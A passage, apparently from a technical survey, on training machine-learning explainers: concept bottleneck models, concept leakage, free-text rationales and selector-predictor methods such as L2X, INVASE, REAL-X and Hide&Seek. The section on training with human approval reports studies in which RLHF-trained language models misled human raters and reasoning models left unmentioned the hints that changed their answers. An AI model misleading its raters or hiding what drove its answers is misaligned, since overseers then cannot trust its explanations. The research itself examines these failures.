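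Experts had not labelled any of the 9.3 million payments with concepts, but the retailer already had handwritten rules. The researchers linked these rules to concepts through about 300 associations that specialists checked. For example, a rule that fires when a user has tried several cards in the past week adds the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". This gave them noisy explanations for the whole dataset. Three fraud analysts then labelled 1,561 payments by hand. The researchers used 1,000 to adjust the network and 561 to test it.

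On payments labelled by the rules, the network's average AUC over the 12 concepts was 0.84. On the analysts' labels it was 0.54, barely better than guessing (0.5). Adjusting the network on the analysts' labels raised this to 0.61. The concept "Suspicious items" improved from 0.29 to 0.71, but four concepts got worse, and four ended below 0.5. Three of the four that ended below 0.5 were signs of a legitimate payment, which the old rules rarely covered.

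The drop from 0.84 to 0.54 suggests that the same concept names covered different things in the rules' labels and the analysts' labels. "Suspicious customer" had an AUC of 0.94 against the rules' labels and 0.46 against the analysts'. The analysts were also an imperfect standard, since their fraud decisions were right only 60% to 64% of the time in a small test. Balayan and colleagues suggest that disagreement among the analysts may explain why results for some concepts got worse.

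### Concept bottleneck models

In TED, the label and the reason are both outputs, and nothing forces the label to depend on the reason. A concept bottleneck model makes the label depend on the explanation by design. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a network $g$ that predicts human-named concepts from the input and a second network $f$ that predicts the label from those concepts alone:

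$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

For knee X-rays, $\hat{c}$ contains ten clinical findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and $\hat{y}$ is the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can set that concept to zero and see the new prediction. Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit shows only how the model's prediction changes, since removing a real bone spur might not improve the patient's arthritis.

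They compare three ways of training the two networks. Independent training fits $f$ to the true concepts. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then trains $f$ on its predictions. Joint training minimises one loss:

$$\sum_i \Bigl[ L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)), y_i\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\bigr) \Bigr]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much predicting the concepts matters compared with predicting the label.

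| | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square) | Bird species misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy by a few percentage points on the birds, which the models classified into 200 species using 112 attributes such as wing colour. When Koh and colleagues simulated an expert correcting some of the concepts, the models became substantially more accurate than an ordinary network.

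The bird attributes are weaker evidence of good explanations than they seem. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so a crow photographed with its wings hidden would still be labelled "black wings". A network can therefore do well on the concepts by recognising the species and recalling its attributes, although the bottleneck is supposed to make it infer the species from the attributes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used post-hoc methods to look for the parts of the input behind each concept, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

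### Concept leakage

A bottleneck explains the label only if each concept represents what its name describes. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained a second network to predict from those two outputs whether a digit was odd or even. The images contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were always false and the second network should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%.

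The extra information came from the concept probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the concept network might give "4" a probability of 0.03 for the 9 and 0.0001 for the 0. Both amount to "not a 4", but the second network can use the difference to tell the digits apart. The concept network was trained without the odd-or-even labels, so leakage does not require joint training. This is the encoding problem from the previous section, with the extra information carried by the exact value of a concept score.

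Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment, the label was 1 if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for only two of them. If those two have the same sign, they determine the label. Otherwise, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the best possible AUC from the true concepts is 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because each of its two concept outputs also contained information about the third number.

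Mahinpei and colleagues tried giving the model a spare output for the missing concept, but it did not reliably learn that concept. Making the concept outputs uncorrelated was not enough either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 removes the information in the decimals, but many rounded concepts together can still reveal more than intended. Independent training prevents $f$ from learning to use the leaked values, because $f$ trains only on true concepts. However, independent training did worse than joint training in both of Koh and colleagues' tasks, so some of the joint models' advantage may come from leakage.

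Accurate concepts can leak too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that hides the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict "male". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best that anyone could achieve with the true concepts:

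$$\Lambda = \max(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy from true concepts},\ 0)$$

A model can have a low leakage score even if its concepts don't explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four architectures, measured as how much more information a predicted concept gives about the label than the concept's true value does. One of them, ECBM, scored 0.002 while the others scored 0.05 to 0.11, because ECBM predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

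Leakage matters in practice when someone corrects a concept. The correction replaces a number that carried extra information with a plain 0 or 1, and the prediction can get worse. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

$$\eta(S) = \text{average loss after correcting } S - \text{average loss before}$$

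Earlier work argued that leakage is harmless if the leaked information covers everything the concepts miss and each concept's information stays in that concept's output. Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm can still be arbitrarily large when a model meets the second condition exactly and comes as close as we like to meeting the first.

Correcting only some concepts can make a prediction worse, even without leakage. Suppose a model adds one point of severity for a bone spur and one for a narrow joint space. For one patient, it misses a real spur and wrongly reports a narrow joint space, so its total of 1 is correct by luck. A radiologist who corrects only the spur raises the total to 2, which makes the prediction wrong. Training a model to do well once every concept is correct does not reliably prevent this. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for any increase in loss as concepts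 are corrected, which makes harmful corrections substantially rarer and less damaging in their tests. This matters because a model may have hundreds of concepts, and few users will check them all. Replacing expert concept labels with machine-made ones makes longer lists of concepts practical, but leaves users more to check.

### Free-text explanations

The best-known dataset of free-text explanations is e-SNLI, which Camburu and colleagues published in 2018. Each example has two sentences, a label that says whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and an explanation of the label. In one example, the first sentence describes a baby who finds a guitar fun to play with, and the second is "A blonde baby." The label is "neutral", and the explanation is "Not all babies are blonde." The training set contains 549,367 examples.

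A model trained on these explanations can produce the label and the reason in either order. It can predict the label first and then write a reason, which therefore cannot have influenced the label. It can also write the reason first and predict the label from it, which makes the reason a kind of concept bottleneck.

The wording of an explanation can also reveal the label. An explanation of the form "not all X are Y" points to "neutral" whatever X and Y are, so a model can select a label first and then signal it through the sentence pattern. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, note that the label of an e-SNLI example is easy to infer from the structure of its explanation. They warn that a model given human explanations at test time may seem to improve when the explanations have in effect given it the answers.

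Wiegreffe and Marasović review dozens of explanation datasets in *Teach Me to Explain* (2021). They describe problems with the free-text explanations researchers collect, including repeated templates and uneven quality, and recommend stricter quality control and more varied annotators. When a dataset has only one explanation per example, a model also loses marks for giving a different valid reason.

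### Do explanations help a model learn its task?

Hase and Bansal looked at earlier work that trained language models to produce explanations alongside labels, and found no reported improvement in task performance. They call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on how well it does the task. If a model used the reasons it learns to write, we might expect them to improve its predictions.

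They then tried giving the model explanations of similar training examples, retrieved for each new input. They built an artificial task in which this should help. Each input is a list of numbers that begins with a code. The code determines which two numbers the model must count, and the explanation gives the code's meaning. With code 962, for instance, the answer might be 1 if the list contains more 80s than 40s.

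With 5,000 training examples, the model scored below 65% without explanations and above 98% with them. With 50,000 examples and no explanations, it reached only 87%. So explanations can help far more than extra labels when they supply a fact that the model needs and cannot easily infer.

The benefit disappeared on real data. With the full e-SNLI training set, accuracy was 91.4% with retrieved explanations and 91.1% without. Two datasets about relations between people, places and things gave similar results, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Those two datasets are a weak test because they had only 203 and 169 explanations, but e-SNLI had one for every training example.

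Hase and Bansal list six conditions for retrieval to work. The explanation must tell the model something it could not infer as well from the input alone. It must also be relevant to other examples, easy to find from a new input, and in a form the model can learn to interpret. Both the classifier and the retrieval system must work reasonably well before each can help train the other. They suspect the real datasets fail at least one condition, but don't know which. Their classifier was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Newer models know more, so they need fewer explanations, but they also understand them better.

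One of their experiments tests whether explanations can separate two features that always agree, like the drain and the lung edge in the previous section. They gave the model two pairs of numbers whose counts always agreed in training, along with an explanation that named the pair that mattered. On test data where the pairs disagreed half the time, the model scored about 75%, the score it would get by answering 1 whenever either pair pointed to 1. Adding the explanation to the input did not make the model ignore the other pair, whereas the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues did make networks switch rules.

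### The expert's reason and the model's reason

A model trained on radiologists' explanations can base its diagnosis on a chest drain in the X-ray and still produce an explanation that refers to the lung edge. This can happen because the training loss compares the model's explanation only with the radiologists', not with the computation that produced the diagnosis.

Sharing a network does not prevent this, because the layers that produce the label and those that produce the reason can use different parts of the same activation. Balayan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in JOEL, where the network may not use what the concepts mean even though they feed directly into the decision. This can happen through leakage, for example.

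We can test a reason by changing the input it cites. If TED gives a score of 65 as the reason a loan applicant is a bad risk, we can raise the score to 75 and run the model again. If the prediction stays the same, the reason was wrong about the model, even if every loan officer would have given it. An explainer trained on such measurements would be penalized for these mistakes, but one trained on loan officers' reasons is not.

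Codella and colleagues answer that TED is meant to replicate the reasoning of the people who use it, not to describe the model. They define an explanation as information that helps a user verify an output, and argue that describing a model's internals suits engineers better than doctors or loan officers. They also cite guidance on European data-protection law that calls for simple ways to convey the rationale for a decision but does not always require an explanation of the algorithm.

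This is a good defence when the user can check the reason independently. If the model's explanation mentions a thin lung edge, a radiologist can look for it on the film. If she finds it, it supports the diagnosis regardless of how the network reached it. If she doesn't, she has grounds to reject the diagnosis.

The defence is weaker for people affected by a decision. Hind and colleagues write that loan applicants want to know what they could change to get a different result. That depends on the model. An applicant who is told "insufficient salary" may find a better-paid job and be rejected again because the model's decision was based on something else.

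Auditors face a similar problem. Hind and colleagues count it as an advantage that TED never produces a new reason, so a regulator can read the complete list of reasons for rejecting a loan. But the list contains only reasons that the experts were willing to write down. If the model has learned to reject people from certain postcodes, that reason will not be on the list.

### Training on human approval

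People can also rate explanations that the model writes. Training then makes highly rated explanations more likely, often using a second model that predicts the ratings. Judging an explanation usually takes less effort than writing one, and the model can learn to write better explanations than its raters would.

Raters judge an explanation using only the input, the prediction and the text. A radiologist will probably rate an explanation that cites the lung edge higher than one that cites the drain, so if the network relied on the drain, her ratings train it to cite the lung edge instead. Hind and colleagues cite research in which people preferred simpler and more coherent explanations even over ones more likely to be true, so careful raters can create this problem too.

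Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured a related effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models on human ratings. The researchers gave people a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the answers were no more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The study measured the correctness of answers, not the faithfulness of explanations. But participants could in principle check an answer against the passage, whereas people have no comparable way to check a claim about a model's internals.

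Language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and several groups have tested whether this reasoning is faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025. The test detects only omissions, so the rest of the reasoning may have been accurate.

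*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used newer models and tested more broadly whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to related questions. The explanations helped more than those written by other models, though a minority were seriously misleading. The two results are compatible, because an explanation can describe a model's usual criteria correctly and still leave out the hint that changed a particular answer.

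## Training on task labels alone

Most medical datasets label what each image shows but don't include the reasons for the label. An explainer can still learn from these labels which parts of an input matter, without anyone writing or rating explanations, because a model can predict the label from those parts alone.

### The selector and the predictor

The method trains two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and chooses which features stay visible. A predictor then has to name the label from the visible features. Each training step works as follows:

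1. The selector reads an input $x$ and gives each feature a probability of staying visible.
2. A random draw from these probabilities produces a mask $s$, where $s_i = 1$ means that feature $i$ is visible and $s_i = 0$ means that it is hidden.
3. A blank replaces every hidden feature, which gives the masked input $m(x,s)$.
4. The predictor outputs a probability for each label.
5. Both networks adjust their weights to increase the objective

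$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_{\text{sel}}(s \mid x)}\bigl[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\bigr]$$

The first term rewards the pair for predicting the label, which is a trainable version of the sufficiency requirement. $R(s)$ usually counts the visible features, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. Suppose the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 from 5 patches of a film and 0.95 from 20 patches. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the objective is −0.16 for 5 patches and −0.25 for 20, so the short explanation scores higher. At $\lambda = 0.001$ it is −0.11 and −0.07, so the long one scores higher. The size of the explanation therefore depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses.

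After training, the selector explains a new film in one pass. To explain a target model instead of the data, we use the model's predictions as $y$.

### L2X, INVASE and text rationales

Sampling zeros and ones has no useful derivative, so the selector cannot learn by ordinary gradient descent. The main methods differ mostly in how they solve this problem.

*Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X, which keeps a fixed number $k$ of features for every input. It aims to maximise the mutual information between the visible features and the target model's output, which is how much seeing those features reduces uncertainty about the output. Nobody can compute this exactly for a realistic model, so L2X maximises a lower bound, which is the objective above with the limit $k$ in place of the penalty. It makes $k$ independent choices of a feature, replaces each hard choice with a smooth approximation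 called a Concrete or Gumbel-softmax sample, and keeps every feature picked at least once.

Independent choices can pick the same feature twice. If a selector with $k = 2$ gives two words equal weight and ignores the rest, it will show only one of them half the time. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) gives an example in which L2X's selection from a film review reduced a sentiment model's confidence from 0.93 to 0.52. It reports gains of up to 1% from a better sampling procedure.

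L2X's predictor is a separate network from the target model. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) shows that the L2X objective trains the selector and predictor to imitate a fixed classifier, with the hidden features set to zero. Covert and colleagues add that the mutual-information interpretation holds only if the target model outputs the true label probabilities and the predictor outputs the true probabilities given the visible features. Few models meet the first condition, and the second fails badly in the digit example below.

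INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar published in 2019, makes a separate random choice for each feature, so the number of visible features can vary between inputs. It estimates the selector's gradient from the identity

$$\nabla_\beta\, \mathbb{E}[h(s)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[h(s)\, \nabla_\beta \log q_{\text{sel}}(s \mid x; \beta)\bigr]$$

where $\beta$ stands for the selector's weights and $h(s)$ for the quantity in brackets in the objective. In effect, INVASE tries a mask, measures how well the predictor does with it, and makes good masks more likely. These estimates are noisy. To reduce the noise, INVASE compares the predictor with another network that sees the whole input.

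Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola had already used a selector and a predictor for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). Their selector picks words from a beer review, and their predictor estimates the reviewer's rating for one aspect of the beer, such as its smell. Scattered words are hard to read, so they penalise gaps as well as length:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_t s_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |s_t - s_{t-1}|$$

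The second sum counts how often the selection starts or stops. Four adjacent words in the middle of a review add 2 to it, while four isolated words add 8. The result is usually a phrase, which they call a rationale.

### Ten digits and ten pixels

The objective rewards the two networks for getting the label right together, so it also rewards the pixel code described earlier, in which the predictor gets the digit from the position of one black pixel out of 784. This code works as long as the predictor can distinguish a blank from a black pixel.

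This code gets the best possible prediction term, $\log 1 = 0$, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per image. Suppose that, without a code, a selection of 20 pixels lets the predictor give the correct digit a probability of 0.95. The objective is then about $-0.05 - 20\lambda$, which is worse than $-\lambda$ for any positive $\lambda$. The pair can improve slightly on the code by using an image with no visible pixels to mean "0".

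Jethani and colleagues found that L2X encoded its predictions in its choice of pixels. It reached 96.0% accuracy with one pixel per image, close to the 97.8% of a network that saw whole images. They had tried L2X with between 1 and 200 pixels and kept the smallest number whose accuracy was within 5% of the full network's. This is a sensible way to look for a short explanation, but here it selected the one-pixel model, which relied on this encoding.

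They prove in their first lemma that this is the best solution under fairly general conditions. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with each visible feature, then the optimal pair never shows more than one feature per input. In the proof, $D$ features give $D + 1$ masks that show at most one feature, so each class can have its own mask, and a predictor that maps each mask to its class makes no mistakes. Showing more features would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

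When labels are noisy, each mask can stand for a set of probabilities, such as "80% a 4, 20% a 9". There are 307,721 ways to show at most two of an image's 784 pixels, while the standard MNIST training set has only 60,000 images. The choice of which pixels to show could therefore encode a separate prediction for every training image.

### Features that decide which others matter

A subtler failure involves what Jethani and colleagues call a control-flow feature, which determines which other features are relevant. Their example is troponin, a blood test for heart damage, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan may best predict whether the patient will survive. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A good explanation would show troponin for every patient, but a jointly trained selector can leave it out, because selecting the heart scan already reveals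 to the predictor that troponin was abnormal.

Their second lemma covers labels that follow a decision tree in which each branch ends in a different set of features. To prove it, they compare a selector that shows every feature on the path with one that shows only the features at the end. Both allow predictions as good as those made from all the features, because each final set identifies its branch. The second selector has a smaller penalty because it shows fewer features, so training leads to a selector that omits the control-flow features, which determine the branch.

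*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a small example. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be independent fair coin flips. A binary label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 0$. A selector shows only $a$ when $c = 1$ and only $b$ when $c = 0$. A predictor trained with this selector is right 90% of the time. Someone who knew the value of $a$ but not why the selector had shown it would be right only 70% of the time, because the label depends on $a$ in only half the cases.

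Puli and colleagues define encoding as a violation of the no-encoding requirement given earlier. Let $E_v$ be 1 when the selector chooses the feature set $v$ and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once the values in $v$ are known. The definition covers both the single pixel and the missing control-flow feature.

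It also covers a kind of encoding that is hard to notice in text. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," the words "not great" describe the film, but "terrible" is usually a stronger sign of a negative review. A selector can use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then highlight "terrible", which describes the reviewer's day. A reader would probably accept the highlighted word because it looks like a reason and predicts the right label.

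### Training the predictor on random masks

The pixel code works only if the predictor learns it. Jethani and colleagues prevent this in their method, REAL-X, by training the predictor on masks that have nothing to do with the selector. Each feature is visible with probability 0.5:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\bigl[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,r); \theta)\bigr]$$

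Because a random mask contains no information about the label, the best predictor outputs $p(y \mid x_S)$ for whichever features $S$ are visible. The selector then maximises the usual objective, but it can no longer change the predictor. If the selector shows one black pixel from the top row, the predictor gives every digit a probability of about 0.1. Researchers can train the predictor before the selector or alongside it, and Jethani and colleagues found that both performed similarly.

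EVAL-X uses the same idea to test other methods. It trains a separate evaluator on random masks and then measures how well the evaluator predicts labels from a method's selections. An evaluator trained on the selections themselves would learn the code, so the test would fail to detect it.

An evaluator trained on random masks must make predictions from any subset of features, which is difficult when there are many features. Jethani and colleagues checked their evaluator, EVAL-X, on data with 11 features by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X slightly underestimated the results, but REAL-X still ranked first. This check is not possible for images. If each of 784 pixels is visible with probability 0.5, nearly every training mask leaves between 350 and 434 pixels visible, so the evaluator is practically never trained on an image with only 20 visible pixels.

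### How REAL-X performed

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X used to test whether the random masks account for any difference in results. The first test used three synthetic datasets with 11 features each, in which the sign of the last feature determines which others affect the label. The table gives the range across the three datasets.

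| | Control-flow feature selected | Relevant features selected | Share of selections that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 93.5–98.4% | 2.6–10.7% |
| L2X | 24.3–61.5% | 78.5–81.1% | 19.0–22.0% |
| INVASE | 37.6–47.2% | 80.4–86.3% | 1.1–3.1% |
| BASE-X | 24.5–35.0% | 75.6–84.7% | 1.1–1.6% |

The random masks made a large difference. BASE-X, which does not use them, missed the control-flow feature at least 65% of the time. But REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE or BASE-X.

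On handwritten digits, all four methods looked accurate until EVAL-X scored them:

| | Accuracy with the method's own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

BASE-X often signalled a 1 or a 7 by showing very few pixels or none. INVASE seemed to fail for a different reason, since it chose much the same pixels for every digit. REAL-X also lost 7 points, perhaps because its selector learned to exploit mistakes specific to its predictor.

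The third test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them with an enlarged heart. A network given the whole image was right 78.0% of the time. L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, close to guessing, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. REAL-X did best under EVAL-X. Its selections followed the margins of the heart, which doctors use to judge the heart's size.

EVAL-X somewhat favours REAL-X, because REAL-X trains its selector against a predictor built in the same way as the evaluator. Rankings by two radiologists avoid this problem. They looked at 50 films, each with the four methods' selections in random order, and ranked the selections by whether they provided enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X did best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The gap is large, though the panel was small.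 But the radiologists judged whether the selected regions were useful for diagnosis, so their rankings don't show whether REAL-X would correctly identify a network that relied on chest drains.

### Encoding that random masks allow

REAL-X stops the predictor from reading a code, but the selector still receives the whole input and can use features that it does not show. In the coin example, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 to the label matching $a$ when only $a$ is visible. If the selector shows $a$ only when $c = 1$, the label matches $a$ in 90% of those cases. The average log-probability is then −0.44, compared with −0.61 for a selector that always shows $a$. Adding $c$ to the selection raises it to −0.33. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that improvement exceeds the penalty for a second feature. With $\lambda = 0.2$ it does not, so the best selection for REAL-X leaves out $c$ but encodes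 it in the choice of which feature to show.

EVAL-X has the same weakness when used as a test. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score cannot encode. But short explanations rarely reach that score, and below it EVAL-X can rank an explanation that encodes above one that does not. In the coin example, it scores the encoding selector at −0.44 and a selector that always shows $c$ at −0.69. They also examined two older tests, ROAR and FRESH, which score an explanation by how little the remaining features reveal about the label. Both give the encoding selector a perfect score, because the other two coins reveal nothing about the label once the relevant coin is removed.

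Puli and colleagues therefore measure encoding directly, as the average mutual information between $E_v$ and the label given the visible values. This average is zero exactly when an explanation does not encode, and it is about 0.10 nats for the encoding selector in the coin example. They combine it with EVAL-X in a score called STRIPE-X and prove that this score ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They used it to find encoding in explanations that large language models had generated for the sentiment of film reviews, even though those models had not been trained jointly with a predictor.

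*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) shows that a selection reveals nothing extra if and only if its probability depends solely on the values of the selected features. The encoding selector breaks this rule because whether it shows $a$ depends on $c$.

They tested existing methods on a problem with ten binary features in five pairs, where the label is the square of the number of pairs in which both features are 1. Because there are only 1,024 possible inputs, they could calculate the lowest error any selector could achieve with a given number of features without leaking information. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another method, TabNet, all had lower error than this, so they must have leaked information. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, even though two features can't determine it.

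Their method, SUWR, starts with every feature hidden. It reveals one or more features, then uses their values to decide whether to stop or reveal others. It can never hide a feature again. In the coin example, it could reveal $c$ first and then $a$ or $b$. No hidden value can influence the selection, so SUWR cannot leak. On the 11-feature benchmark, it always found the control-flow feature and usually predicted the label better than the other methods. The main drawback is that its first choice cannot depend on the input. For chest X-rays, SUWR would have to start with the same patch on every image, or choose the first patch at random with the same probabilities each time.

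### Hide&Seek and random replacement values

Training a predictor for every subset is hard, and a joint predictor only has to handle the subsets that its selector uses. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, keep joint training but get rid of the blank. Their selector gives each feature a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

$$z = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \hat{x}$$

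where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and each $\hat{x}_i$ is a random value of that feature from the dataset. If a borrower is 60, the weight for age is 0.9 and the random age is 35, the predictor sees 57.5. A weight near zero leaves only the random age, which looks like any other age, so there is no obvious blank to use as a code. The formula is also smooth, so both networks can learn by ordinary gradient descent. The price of large weights starts near zero and rises with the square of the training time. When it rose in a straight line instead, Hide&Seek found only 78% of the relevant features, compared with 98%.

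Ellinson and colleagues illustrate the problem with blanks using switch features, which affect the label only through the range they fall in. Suppose a patient's temperature matters only by being above or below 38°C. The selector can hide the temperature whenever it is below 38°C, and the predictor can learn that a blank means "below 38°C". The predictions stay the same but the penalty is smaller, so this pair scores better than one that always shows the temperature. If 80% of patients are below 38°C, 80% of the explanations can leave out the temperature.

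In general, there is a pair that wrongly leaves out a switch feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range, and that has a better objective value than the honest pair. Training may fail to find this pair, or may find another code that leaves out the feature even more often.

On the 11-feature benchmark, the rate is 50% because the switch is equally likely to be positive or negative. INVASE selected the switch about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, while REAL-X and Hide&Seek both had medians of 100%. The table gives the share of relevant features each method found on the three datasets with a switch, followed by the share of its selections that were irrelevant.

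| | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | Dataset 6 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99% / 4% | 97% / 3% | 98% / 4% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 98% / 15% | 88% / 9% | 91% / 4% | 76 seconds |
| INVASE | 90% / 4% | 83% / 1% | 90% / 9% | 79 minutes |
| L2X | 44% / 65% | 53% / 57% | 53% / 47% | 3 seconds |

INVASE missed relevant features because of the missing switch. When Ellinson and colleagues corrected that one mistake by hand, INVASE found over 99% of them. L2X's results depend heavily on how researchers set it up, since it found 78.5% to 81.1% of the relevant features on the same three datasets in Jethani and colleagues' tests.

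Hide&Seek was less dominant on harder data. Ellinson and colleagues used known rules to label real credit-card records, in which consecutive monthly bills are highly correlated. On a scale where 100 means a perfect selection, Hide&Seek scored 71 to 81 on the three tasks with a switch, compared with 57 to 74 for INVASE and 52 to 66 for REAL-X. On one task without a switch, INVASE scored 100 and Hide&Seek 67. With 89 irrelevant features added to the synthetic data, REAL-X was slightly ahead on one switch task and INVASE was well ahead on another.

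Hide&Seek draws each replacement from that feature's overall distribution and ignores the features that remain visible. This is called marginal sampling, and the predictor may still be able to detect replacements. For example, if a borrower's bills for May and July are both about $5,000 and the bill for June is $12, the June figure is probably random. A predictor could learn to recognise such mismatches and use them as it would use blanks. In tests with correlations of up to 0.9, Hide&Seek still found the switch at least 99.4% of the time, so its predictor does not seem to have learned to do this.

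Ellinson and colleagues state that leakage is impossible if features are either fully visible or fully hidden and each hidden feature is replaced with a sample from its conditional distribution given the visible features. Their proof treats the choice of features as fixed, but a real selector's choice depends on the input. Suppose the only feature is a fair coin, the label equals the coin, and the selector shows the coin when it is 1 and hides it when it is 0. The predictor then receives a 0 only when the coin was a hidden 0, so a randomly drawn 0 reveals the label exactly, even though the explanation marks the coin as irrelevant. The guarantee holds if the selector also meets Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition.

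Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as a method that avoids leakage, but Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it leaks. They disagree mostly because they define leakage differently. REAL-X's predictor cannot learn a code from the masks, but its selector can still base its choice on features that it hides.

### Rationales that follow spurious correlations

Even a selector that doesn't encode the label in its selections can choose a feature that has little to do with the disease. Suppose the presence of a chest drain matches the diagnosis on 95% of films at hospital A and 75% at hospital B, while the lung edge matches it on 80% at both. With equal numbers of films from each hospital, the drain matches on 85% overall, so the selector will choose it if the penalty allows only one feature. REAL-X and Hide&Seek would do the same, because they also reward whatever predicts the label best. The drain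 is the right choice if $y$ is the output of a network that relies on drains, but not if we want to learn about the disease.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola used beer reviews in which a beer that scores well for smell usually scores well for taste too. A selector trained on the smell ratings can therefore pick words about taste. They reduced this problem by choosing reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

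*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses data from several environments. It trains a second predictor that is also given each example's environment, and penalises the selector if this predictor does better than the ordinary one. In the hospital example, adding the hospital as an input lowers the average log loss of a predictor given the drain from 0.423 to 0.380, because the drain is more reliable at hospital A. The loss of a predictor given the lung edge stays at 0.500. The selector chooses the lung edge only if the penalty has a weight of at least 1.84. The AND-mask of Parascandolo and colleagues would not block the drain here, because the drain points in the same direction at both hospitals.

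*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs no environment labels. It rewards a selection for making the label harder to predict from what is left, rather than for predicting the label itself. If the lung edge contains everything the drain could reveal about the diagnosis, removing the drain makes prediction no harder, so the selector gains no more from choosing it than from choosing noise. But if the drain adds information, as it does when a colleague has already made the diagnosis from an earlier film, removing it makes prediction harder and the selector is rewarded for choosing it. The reward also resembles the ROAR and FRESH scores, on which the encoding selector in the coin example got full marks.

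## Training on the results of existing explanation methods

A selector learns from labels alone which features matter. We can instead run an existing explanation method, even a slow one, on many cases and train an explainer to predict its results. Researchers call this amortisation, because the computation used for training is spread over many later explanations. The existing method can be a formula such as SHAP or an intervention, which means changing something in the input or inside the network and recording the effect on the output.

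### A Shapley calculation with three features

Suppose a network scores films for pneumothorax using a drain, a visible lung edge, and a marker showing that the patient was lying down. These are its scores, with invented numbers, when it knows only some of the features:

| Known features | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Drain | 0.4 |
| Lung edge | 0.3 |
| Lying down | 0.1 |
| Drain, lung edge | 0.6 |
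| Drain, lying down | 0.7 |
| Lung edge, lying down | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.9 |

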